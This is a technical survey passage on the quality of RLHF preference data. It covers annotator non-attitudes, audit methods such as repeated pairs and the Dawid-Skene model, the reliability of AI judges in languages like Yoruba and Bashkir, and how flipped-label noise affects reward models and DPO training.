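Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions about which they have no opinion. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing happens in preference data. They place annotators' answers on a scale from strong signal to none:

- A genuine preference carries the strongest signal and stays stable over time and across different wordings.
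- A constructed preference carries partial signal, because the person forms it on the spot from whatever stands out.
- A "non-attitude" carries no signal, because the person has no preference but has to answer anyway.
- A measurement artifact, such as a rating from someone who misread the task, also carries no signal about values.

Their most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated on a 100-point scale. Some annotators happened to rate the same answer more than once. One gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

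Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 repeated ratings in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, the 57% share of non-attitudes does not apply to ratings in general. The classification also depends partly on the content, since a very inconsistent rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition. An annotator whose scores drift from day to day may also still make the same choice between two answers.

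The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people based in the United States rated how harmful English prompts were. They did not compare answers. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the rater's ratings}}$$

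A careful rater who saw a large difference between a mild and a serious threat to privacy could get a high value, so a high value doesn't mean that someone rated the same prompt differently on two occasions.

The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be 11%, and the two counts combined would be 18.7%. The 18.6% may therefore combine the two comparisons. Some verdicts would change by chance with any choice of five raters, so the right control is to remove a random half of the raters and count the changes.

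More worryingly, the more consistent raters in the same data gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. If inconsistent ratings are skewed in one direction, adding more raters won't average out the skew. But Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

### Answers that are too alike

Even people with firm preferences will produce near-random labels if the two answers hardly differ. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.1 gives the better answer a 52.5% chance of winning, while a gap of 1 gives it 73%. Even with a perfect reward model, a team would need about 2,500 held-out pairs to detect the signal if every pair had the smaller gap, but about 30 if every pair had the larger one. The same annotators, working with the same care, can therefore produce a chance-level dataset or a clearly learnable one, depending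 on which answers they see.

Candidate answers from language models are often alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time. A grieving person who wants a reply that draws on their faith can't express that preference if all four answers are secular.

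The researchers then tested how this affects training. They used prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge label the answers according to one value at a time, for example by always choosing the more traditional answer. The judge applied the same rule in every version of the dataset, so the versions differed only in their answers. When the answers were sampled independently, fine-tuned models beat the original model only about half the time, close to chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When a single model wrote four answers together, with an instruction to represent diverse values, the win rate rose to about 70 to 90%.

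The effect might be smaller with human labels, because the judge's rule was simpler than a person's taste. Win rates also measure the tuned model's behaviour rather than the accuracy of a reward model. But the experiment shows that a preference can be impossible to learn from one set of answers and easy to learn from another.

Community Alignment uses this method to write its opening answers. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they can't show whether people are evenly split or a clear majority prefers one answer.

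A team with chance-level labels can run a small version of this experiment by asking its annotators to compare about 100 pairs of deliberately different answers. If each annotator makes stable choices, the annotators probably do have preferences, and the original answers were too similar to reveal them. Agreement between annotators may not rise, because varied answers also bring out differences in values. If only one or two models can write the language, similar answers are hard to avoid, so people may have to write some of the answers themselves.

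### Tools for finding the cause

The main audit methods differ in how many annotators they need and in which problems they can detect.

| Method | Annotators per pair | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs | One | Guessing and unstable opinions | Consistent habits, such as choosing the longer answer |
| Questions with known answers | One | Carelessness and misunderstood instructions | Guessing on harder pairs |
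| Dawid-Skene model | Three or more | Annotators who often differ from the rest | Whether they are wrong or have different tastes |
| Filtering by agreement | Two or more | Contested pairs | Why people disagree |

Repeated pairs are the best way to separate real differences from missing preferences, since people with settled tastes usually make the same choice again.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this method with having an expert check the labels. In their model, an annotator considers a share e of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The chances of repeating a choice and of matching the expert are

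$$P(\text{repeat}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e(1-\delta)}{2}, \qquad P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e\,c}{2}$$

Here δ allows for some inconsistency even in careful work. The number c depends on how clear the choices are. If p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, and p_e is the chance that the expert does, then c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½).

Suppose both chances are 70% on every pair, so c is 0.16. A fully careful annotator matches the expert on 58% of pairs, and one who guesses on a fifth of them matches on 56.4%. Telling the two apart with 80% power would take about 5,900 checked pairs. If δ is 0.1, the careful annotator repeats 95% of choices and the other repeats 86%, so about 50 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that even an ideal inspector, who knew exactly how people divide on each pair, would need 100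 to 500 checks per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined.

Repeated items are especially useful in a language with few annotators, since checking them requires neither an expert nor a second person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Someone who guesses throughout would match 15 or more of their 20 earlier choices only about 2% of the time, so 20 repeats are enough to identify a guesser but too few to rank careful annotators. The team should also swap the order of the answers the second time, or someone who always picks the first one will look perfectly consistent.

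Known-answer questions test whether annotators are paying attention. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary pairs. They propose choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they tested, the model matched the human labels on more than 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth.

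They also compared such questions with obvious instructions like "Please select the first option" in an experiment with 90 annotators. Annotators who passed all the checks were more accurate on ordinary pairs than those who failed at least one. The gap was larger for the realistic questions, so those questions were better for identifying good annotators.

A team can't rely on a reward model to choose these questions in a language the model handles poorly. The team could instead use pairs on which several native speakers agree, or the incoherent reading tests that Son and colleagues built as a positive control. Neither kind shows whether an annotator has real preferences on harder pairs, because people who recognise an incoherent answer may still guess between two good ones.

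### Estimating who is reliable

When several people label the same pairs, a team can estimate each annotator's accuracy without knowing the right answers. The standard method is a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use it for preference data with three possible labels: first answer better, second answer better and tie. The method works as follows:

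1. Guess the true label of each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. For each annotator j, calculate how often they give label k when the presumed true label is t. Call this share C⁽ʲ⁾ₜₖ. Also calculate how common each true label is, πₜ.
3. Use these shares to calculate the probability γᵢₜ that the true label of pair i is t, where yᵢⱼ is annotator j's label:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s} \pi_s \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,\,y_{ij}}}$$

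4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

A model that weights annotators by their accuracy can favor the answer that most annotators rejected. Suppose ties are not allowed, both answers are equally likely to be better, and one annotator is right 90% of the time while two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first annotator picks answer A and the others pick B, the relative weights are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for B, so the model gives A an 80% chance of being better.

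This method needs at least three annotators. With two possible labels, two annotators' answers provide three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns: how common one of the true labels is, and two accuracy rates for each annotator. Three annotators provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough in principle. Each annotator also has to label many pairs. In MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores belonged mostly to annotators who had labelled very few.

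For training, Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, removes pairs whose most probable true label is a tie and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree. RGPO raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12%, when every annotator counted equally, to 29%. Contested pairs that it doesn't classify as ties still influence training. Under the published formula, such a pair keeps half the maximum weight even when reliable annotators are evenly split.

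With DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 42.5%, so the gain depended on them. A Qwen model's win rate on the same test fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. RGPO also improved many results on HelpSteer2, but that dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of votes as one annotator.

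The method's main weakness is that it assumes every pair has one true label. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer formal answers and 40% always prefer informal ones. The model will probably treat the formal answers as correct and the other annotators as reliably wrong. It will then count each of their votes for an informal answer as evidence for the formal one. Repeated pairs can help reveal this mistake.

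### Filtering by agreement

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to keep only the pairs people agree on. Gooding and Mansoor tested this with the summary comparisons. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on the same 1,267 randomly chosen pairs.

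The set with a spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate model, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate by a clear margin. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set still improved during training, though more slowly. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model benefits from seeing both easy and difficult comparisons. The effect of deliberately flipping labels is a separate question, because flipping a label doesn't make the two answers more alike.

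The reward model trained on a spread of agreement levels best matched experts' ratings of coherence and relevance. The model trained on the pairs with the highest agreement was much better at judging whether a summary was consistent with its source (a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.35), possibly because people agree more easily on factual mistakes than on good structure. Strict filtering can therefore remove the pairs from which a model could learn about structure.

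Strict filtering also leaves a reward model with few examples of the close comparisons it will face when a policy writes both answers.

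## Labels from AI judges: 62 languages, Yoruba and Bashkir

Many preference datasets for smaller languages get their labels from an AI judge because human annotators are expensive and hard to find. Devine (2024) notes in *Are You Sure?* that more than 70% of the conversations in OpenAssistant, a large dataset that volunteers wrote and rated, are in English or Spanish. For their seven-language benchmark, Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators about $25 an hour, and each pair took 12 minutes, so a human comparison cost about $5. They estimate that nearly 400,000 calls to AI judges cost about $660. A human comparison therefore cost roughly 3,000 times as much as a call to a judge, although the annotators also checked facts and wrote their reasons.

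A reward model trained on AI labels learns to predict the judge's choices, so its accuracy on AI-labelled pairs can't show whether the labels match what speakers of the language prefer. A judge that always picks the longer answer produces consistent labels that are easy to learn, even if native speakers don't care about length. If the judge picks at random, the reward model will stay at 50% accuracy, even if native speakers would agree on every pair.

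Asking the judge again doesn't solve this problem, because repetition averages out random variation but makes a systematic mistake look more certain. If a judge picks the worse of two answers 90% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts will be wrong 99% of the time.

### Ranking the same answers five times

Devine had GPT-4 repeat its rankings to find out which AI labels were stable. The dataset has 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, each with answers from seven language models. GPT-4 ranked every set of seven answers five times, with the answers in a new random order each time. Devine set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, so most of the variation probably came from the changes in order.

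Only 8.4% of top answers came top in all five rankings, and 20.2% of bottom answers came bottom in all five. Requiring all five to agree makes the rankings look less consistent than they are. An answer with a 61% chance of coming top in each ranking would come top in all five only 8.4% of the time, and guessing would put it top in just 14% of rankings. Some sets of answers also have no clear winner. Devine gives the example of three answers that all correctly name Paris as the capital of France in slightly different words.

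To measure the stability of a whole ranking, Devine used Kendall's W, a coefficient from 1939. For m rankings of n answers without ties, it is

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here R_i is the sum of the ranks that answer i received, and R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every answer has the same rank sum. With five rankings of seven answers, random orderings give an average W of 0.2. If four rankings are identical and the fifth is their exact reverse, W is 0.36.

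W can be low even when the preference pair is reliable. Devine built each pair from the answers with the best and worst combined rankings. If the same answers ranked first and last every time while the five in between were ordered randomly, W would average only 0.71. Devine suggests that comparing only the top and bottom answers might work better.

Devine then used ORPO, a relative of DPO, to tune an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model separately on all the pairs, on the half with the highest W, and on a random half as a control. The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks.

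| Test language | All pairs | Most consistent half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.65 | 7.74 | 7.41 |
| English | 7.98 | 7.98 | 7.72 |
| French | 7.84 | 7.78 | 7.51 |
| German | 7.28 | 7.70 | 7.03 |
| Japanese | 7.20 | 7.34 | 6.82 |
| Russian | 8.30 | 8.94 | 8.32 |
| Average | 7.71 | 7.91 | 7.47 |

The consistent half did better than the full set in four languages, tied in English and did slightly worse in French. It beat the random half in every language, so the selection seems to have helped. But the average gain over the full set is only 0.2 points, mostly from Russian and German, and each version was trained only once. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and GPT-4 Turbo scored the results, so the gain may partly reflect a closer match to the preferences of one family of models.

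Results were less orderly on a reading test that used no AI judge. Average accuracy across 12 languages was 53.5% after training on all the pairs, 66.2% with the most consistent three quarters, 60.2% with the most consistent half and 66.9% with the most consistent quarter. The untuned model scored 66.4%. If consistency were the main influence, accuracy should not have dropped when the data was cut from three quarters to half, so chance differences between training runs may be large.

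All six chat-test languages have plenty of text, and the training data contain very little from languages with less. Eleven of the 62 languages had only one prompt each, including Urdu, whose prompt was not in the consistent half.

The filter kept 73% of the Greek prompts but only 29% of the Spanish ones, although GPT-4 is surely at least as good at Spanish as at Greek. This is probably because all seven models wrote good Spanish, while some wrote noticeably worse Greek, which made the Greek responses easier to rank. A judge can therefore be more consistent in a language it handles less well.

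### Human labels in seven languages

To check whether an AI judge is right, a team needs labels from people. Mikhailov and colleagues compared 12 AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers. For each pair, the annotator and the judge each picked the better answer or declared a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

The table gives accuracy, averaged over the criteria, for the best judge and one of the weakest. It also gives the accuracy of always answering "tie" and of always giving the most common human label for each language and criterion.

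| Language | Always "tie" | Most common label | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 65.4% | 59.3% | 21.3% |
| French | 58.6% | 75.9% | 63.7% | 38.4% |
| Spanish | 49.1% | 70.5% | 69.1% | 34.4% |
| Norwegian | 51.5% | 64.1% | 65.6% | 32.3% |
| Urdu | 51.7% | 55.7% | 67.7% | 32.1% |
| Hindi | 29.1% | 60.7% | 83.1% | 30.3% |
| Yoruba | 35.1% | 69.4% | 73.2% | 5.9% |
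| Average | 47.7% | 66.0% | 68.8% | 27.8% |

Gemini was the only judge whose average accuracy beat the most-common-label rule, and even Gemini fell short of it in English, French and Spanish.

The judges' labels may still reflect something in the text. The judges called ties far less often than the annotators did, which lowers their accuracy when half the labels are ties. Macro-F1 reduces this problem by giving the three labels equal weight. For each label, it combines the share of the judge's predictions that are right with the share of true cases the judge finds. Gemini's macro-F1 was 49.4, compared with 28.3 for the most-common-label rule, and nine of the 12 judges beat the rule.

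The differences in accuracy between languages are weak evidence of how well a judge reads each one. Gemini was more accurate in Yoruba than in English, mainly because the Yoruba annotators called fewer ties. French annotators called a tie on naturalness in 95.1% of pairs, while Hindi annotators did so in 2.5%. This gap probably reflects how each small group used the tie label.

Answer length may also explain the high scores in Hindi. Hindi annotators preferred the longer answer on overall quality about 87% of the time, counting each tie as half, so a program that always picked the answer with more words would have matched most of their choices. The figure for Yoruba was 64%.

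It's also unclear how close Gemini came to the accuracy ceiling. One person labelled each pair and another checked the work, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often two annotators would independently agree.

### Invalid verdicts in Yoruba

Some judges failed in Yoruba because they rarely gave a usable verdict. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, produced one in 1.9% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 12.9%. Mikhailov and colleagues counted cases without a usable verdict as errors, which explains Llama's accuracy of 5.9%.

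If a team instead replaced each invalid verdict with a coin toss, these judges could look as if they had found no signal. In a choice between two answers, a judge with 12.9% valid verdicts, 90% of them correct, would score about 55%. With 1.9% valid verdicts, it would score about 51%. Leaving out the invalid verdicts is also risky, because the remaining pairs may be unusually easy.

A low rate of valid verdicts may reflect trouble with the required format rather than an inability to read the language. Qwen2.5 7B gave more valid verdicts in Yoruba (56%) than in English (31%), so much of its trouble was with the format. Trying other prompts can help to separate the two causes. A different prompt raised Phi-4-mini's rate in English from 52% to 99%, but its rate in Yoruba stayed below 5% with all three prompts. Llama's rate in Yoruba reached 40% with one of the alternative prompts. For Yoruba,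 the prompts were in Yoruba, and since Anugraha and colleagues found that judges do best with English instructions, English prompts might have produced more valid verdicts.

The Yoruba labels carry a signal. Gemini and GPT-5 gave valid verdicts on every pair and had macro-F1 scores of 49.7 and 46.4, compared with 27.1 for always choosing the most common label. Gemini showed almost no preference for either position and picked the longer Yoruba answer less often than the annotators did, so position and length bias are unlikely to explain its score.

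### Order, length and shared mistakes

In this benchmark, the annotators preferred the first answer in 58 to 64% of the judgments that weren't ties, on every criterion except safety. An AI judge that always picked the first answer would agree with them at the same rate, which is above 50%, without reading either answer.

The researchers therefore showed each pair in both orders. On average, the judges chose the first position both times in 15.0% of cases and the second position both times in 4.2%. Qwen2.5 7B chose the first position both times in 45.7% of cases. The average judge kept its verdict after a swap only 64.8% of the time, compared with 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Position bias was weaker in Yoruba and Hindi than in English. However, these figures include only cases with a valid verdict in both orders, so they leave out many of the Yoruba pairs that were too hard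 for the weaker judges.

Judges also chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did (64.9% of comparisons versus 60.2%). On overall quality, the two rates were practically the same when the answers were within 25% of each other in length, but differed by 9 points when one answer was at least twice as long.

Many judges favoured answers from related models. GPT-5 preferred an older GPT-4 model's answers by 11 points more than expected from the choices of annotators and unrelated judges. In Devine's dataset, GPT-4 gave its own answers the highest average rank. These may have been the best answers, but the labels can't rule out favouritism.

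Using several judges doesn't necessarily correct their mistakes. The five best judges agreed with one another (average κ of 0.46) more than with the annotators (0.28). When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, and their majority vote did slightly worse than Gemini alone. Shared biases or noise in the human labels could explain this. If every judge tended to pick the answer that most people prefer, they would agree with one another more than with any single annotator. Distinguishing between these explanations would require several human labels per pair.

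A judge's explanation can also be convincing when its verdict is wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to read the judges' written reasons, without the answers, and work out which verdict each supported. When the verdict was wrong, readers inferred the judge's choice 87% of the time and the correct label only 2% of the time.

The software that checks such explanations can also fail in a low-resource language. A multilingual model correctly inferred the preferred answer from human annotators' written reasons 81 to 88% of the time in six languages, but only 56% of the time in Yoruba. In Yoruba, it chose response A for all 13 explanations in which annotators called response B the best in every respect.

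### What small judges missed in Bashkir

Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, can be used to test whether AI judges recognise good writing in a language that is rare in their training data. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, tuned six models on Bashkir text. Three open judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters rated the models' writing from 1 to 5, and three native speakers rated 100 of the same texts.

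The rank correlation between judges and speakers was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correct use of Bashkir. The last figure is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.11), but with only 100 texts the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.04 to 0.35. Disagreement among the speakers can't explain much of that weak correlation, because their Krippendorff's α for correct Bashkir was 0.77. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three ratings would then have a reliability of about 0.91.

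On average, the judges rated GPT-2 base, a small and old English model, 2.66 for correct Bashkir and the much larger YandexGPT-5-Lite 2.56. Native speakers gave them 2.33 and 3.82. On grammar, the judges had the order right, but YandexGPT led the weakest model by only 0.76 points in their ratings, compared with 1.78 in the speakers'.

Arabov and Khaybullina also had the judges compare texts in pairs. The judges ranked Mistral-7B above YandexGPT and the native speakers did the reverse, but the other four models were in essentially the same order, so the researchers overstate the difference when they describe the rankings as opposite. Mistral had 18 wins, no losses and 16 ties, and YandexGPT had 16 wins, no losses and 20 ties. Since neither lost a comparison, the judges never preferred one to the other directly. Mistral's lead came entirely from comparisons with weaker models, and the researchers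 did not test whether it was significant.

The pairwise result therefore isn't good evidence that judges reverse Bashkir preferences. The judges could barely tell good Bashkir from bad, which is more serious. This weakness may not extend to larger judges, since the strongest models in the Yoruba test did far better than the small ones.

### Why studies of multilingual judges disagree

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) seems to provide strong evidence against multilingual judges. The study gave five models the same questions and answers in several languages, 25 in all, and treated each language as a separate rater. It reports an average Fleiss' κ of about 0.3, but the published values average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

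But these values are hard to interpret, because the test used only reference answers, which the study treated as correct. One model, Aya Expanse, accepted 96.9% of the answers to reading questions but had a κ of only 0.30. Its accuracy and κ together imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. As with other lopsided labels, κ depends mostly on the rare verdicts, here on whether the model's few rejections fall on the same questions in each language.

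Some of the inconsistency is still substantial. On maths problems, GPT-4o accepted 85% of correct answers, and its verdicts in two languages matched only about 80% of the time. Fu and Liu also found that verdicts in low-resource languages agreed less with those in English, even for Aya, a model trained specifically for multilingual use.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests translation in 29 languages besides English, including Fijian and Dzongkha. A model translates an English text into the other language and back again, and a panel of three AI judges compares the original with the result, so the judges only compare English with English. The researchers validated the panel against professional annotators, but even if it matched them equally well for every language, that would not show that the judges can read Fijian.

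The four studies ask different things of a judge:

| Study | Judges | What the judge reads | What its verdict is checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Liu | Five general models | A correct answer in each language | The same judge's verdicts in other languages |
| Burkert and colleagues | Three models from different companies | Two English texts | Professional annotators |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Twelve models, small to large | Two answers in the same language | One annotator's choice |
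| Arabov and Khaybullina | Three small open models | One Bashkir text | The average of three native speakers |

A judge can therefore do well at checking meaning in English and badly at judging Bashkir prose. The other half of M-GATE supports this. Linguists wrote sentences that test rules English doesn't have, and models judged whether each was grammatical. Most models scored close to chance. The best reached a Matthews correlation of only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Burkert and colleagues had kept the sentences that current models found hardest, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

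A team that has seen their round-trip method might translate both answers into English before asking a judge to choose. This could work when the answers differ mainly in their facts. But translation can fix or introduce wording mistakes, and the implicit reward that Yang and colleagues tested did no better than chance on answers translated into English.

Models in the grammar test accepted bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones. A team that keeps every answer above a single score cut-off could therefore keep badly written answers. The inflated scores that Zhou and colleagues found in lower-resource languages could add to this problem.

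## Deliberately flipped labels: how much noise training can bear

A team rarely knows how many of its labels are wrong, whether they come from people or AI judges. To study the effect of wrong labels, researchers take labels they treat as correct, swap the preferred and rejected answers in a chosen share of pairs, and train on the result. The share of wrong labels is called the noise rate, η, and at 50% the labels are random.

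### What noise costs

Suppose a reward model picks the truly better answer with probability a, and each test label is wrong with probability η, whatever the pair. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η. Rearranging gives

$$\text{measured accuracy} - \tfrac12 = \left(a - \tfrac12\right)(1 - 2\eta)$$

Label noise of 40% in the test set therefore reduces a model's measured margin over chance by four fifths. A measured accuracy of 52% could come from a reward model that is right 70% of the time, if 45% of the test labels were wrong.

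Noise in the training labels slows learning for a similar reason. Flipping a fraction η of the labels at random multiplies the average signal in each label by 1 − 2η, while the random variation between labels stays about the same. Random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the weaker signal takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. Angluin and Laird proved a guarantee of this form in 1988, and Natarajan and colleagues derived a similar one for corrected training losses in 2013.

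The table applies both formulas to a reward model with a true accuracy of 75%. The last column gives the number of held-out pairs needed to detect its signal with 80% power at the 5% level.

| Noise rate | Measured accuracy | Training pairs needed, relative to clean labels | Held-out pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1 | 23 |
| 20% | 65% | 2.8 | 67 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 150 |
| 40% | 55% | 25 | 620 |
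| 45% | 52.5% | 100 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Agreement between annotators gives an estimate of the noise rate. If one answer in each pair really is better, and two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate η on every pair, they agree on (1 − η)² + η² of pairs. Then κ = (1 − 2η)², and the data requirement grows as 1/κ. A κ of 0.2 corresponds to a noise rate of about 28% and requires five times as many pairs as clean labels would. Under these assumptions, the accuracy ceiling is 1 − η, the highest that a given κ allows.

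Flips added by a researcher combine with errors that were already there:

$$1 - 2\eta_{\text{total}} = (1 - 2\eta_{\text{original}})(1 - 2\eta_{\text{added}})$$

If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random raises the noise rate to 40%. An experiment that adds "30% noise" to real preference data may therefore be training on more than 30% wrong labels.

### Errors with a pattern

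If every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below 50%, most labels still favor the better answer in every kind of pair, so enough data will show which answer is better. Errors that depend on the text can make most labels favor the worse answer in some kinds of pair, and more data then strengthens the wrong preference in the model.

Labeling errors that follow a pattern can damage a reward model more than uniform noise does, yet produce a better test result. Suppose the better answer is the shorter one in 70% of pairs, and annotators always label those correctly. In the other 30%, where the better answer is longer, they choose the shorter one 60% of the time, so 18% of all labels are wrong. A reward model that always picks the shorter answer matches 88% of the labels but picks the better answer in only 70% of pairs. With 18% uniform noise, a perfect reward model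 would match just 82% of the labels.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared the two kinds of noise in simulations with known true preferences. The preferences followed a weighted sum of features, and the simulated learner had to recover the weights. With correct labels, the direction of the learned weights was about 9 degrees off. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the error was about 22 degrees when the flips were random and 34 degrees when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

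Errors that favour one position can be harmless or serious, depending on how the team orders the answers. Annotators who choose the first answer whenever they are unsure make more mistakes when the better answer comes second. If the order is random, these mistakes average out, because a reward model scores each answer without seeing its position. If one chatbot's answers always came first, the mistakes would all favour that chatbot, and the reward model could learn to reward its style.

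Errors on close calls also do less harm than one would expect from the noise rate, since the chosen answer is only slightly worse than the other. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested this in a simulated spacecraft landing, with about 25% of comparisons flipped in each noisy condition. A method that learned only from comparisons scored 262 without noise, 258 with flips on near-ties and 250 with flips towards the first option, but only 70 with independent flips. Adding a critic, a component that predicts future rewards, restored the score to 259, so the damage also depended on the learning method. A landing task is only a loose guide to preferences between texts.

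### From 5% to 50% noise

The most complete experiment on language models is by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used two English tasks, summarising online posts and giving helpful answers in a conversation. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter T5 model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and they grouped the answers at random into four pairs.

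They then labelled the pairs with noise rates from 5% to 50%, using three types of noise:

- Random noise flips each label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, so most errors fall on answers with similar scores.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing the two, as an imprecise reward model might.

They tuned the smaller model on each dataset with DPO and measured how often the large model scored the tuned model's answers above the untuned model's. They repeated each experiment five to ten times.

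Training still helped at 45% noise, where the tuned model won more than half of its comparisons. At 50%, where the labels were random, it won less than half, so training made the model worse. Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

The formula for data requirements helps to explain this shape. Flipping 10% of the labels leaves a dataset with 64% of its effective size. Going from 30% to 40% cuts that from 16% to 4%, and at 45% only 1% remains. A large dataset can lose a third of its effective size with little effect, but losing 99% will worsen the results for a dataset of any size.

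More recent experiments show a similar decline at moderate noise. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that the win rate of ordinary DPO on school maths problems fell from 58.7% with no flipped labels to 56.2% with 10% flipped, 47.6% with 20% and 42.1% with 30%.

The result at 45% noise is less encouraging for a small language than it looks. If Gao and colleagues used all 93,000 training prompts in the summary dataset, they had about 370,000 pairs, which at 45% noise carry about as much signal as 3,700 clean ones. A team with 4,000 pairs and the same noise rate would have the equivalent of 40 clean pairs.

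The three types of noise did about equal harm at the same rate, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But in all three types, the better answer remains more likely to win in every pair. None of them simulates a shared preference for short answers or a reward model that makes the same mistake on similar texts, so the experiment provides little evidence about systematic errors.

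The type of noise did matter for filtering. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs that the 11-billion-parameter model scored far enough apart. With stochastic and Gaussian noise, this removed many of the wrong labels and improved the results, even when it discarded more than half the pairs. It didn't help with random noise, because clear pairs were as likely to be mislabelled as close ones. Very strict filtering hurt in every case because it left too little data. Two common restraints on training, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model and more dropout (switching off parts of the network at random), generally didn't help either.

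A team working in Bodo has no trusted reward model to do this filtering. It could ask annotators how sure they are of each label and test whether training improves without the pairs they were unsure about.

### What "79% of accuracy" means

Reward models seem to tolerate noise better than tuned policies. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four English datasets and trained four reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their original accuracy.

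These percentages are hard to interpret because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. The published ratios don't include the original accuracies, so the table shows three possible starting accuracies. Each cell gives the accuracy after flipping, followed by the share of the original margin over chance that remains.

| Share of accuracy kept | Starting at 65% | Starting at 70% | Starting at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
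| 78.9% (lowest) | 51.3%, 9% of margin | 55.2%, 26% of margin | 59.2%, 37% of margin |
| 90.1% | 58.6%, 57% of margin | 63.1%, 65% of margin | 67.6%, 70% of margin |
| 95.4% (highest) | 62.0%, 80% of margin | 66.8%, 84% of margin | 71.6%, 86% of margin |

A model that started at 63.4% and kept 78.9% of its accuracy would be at chance. In the better results, though, a model can keep most of its margin over chance with nearly a third of its labels flipped.

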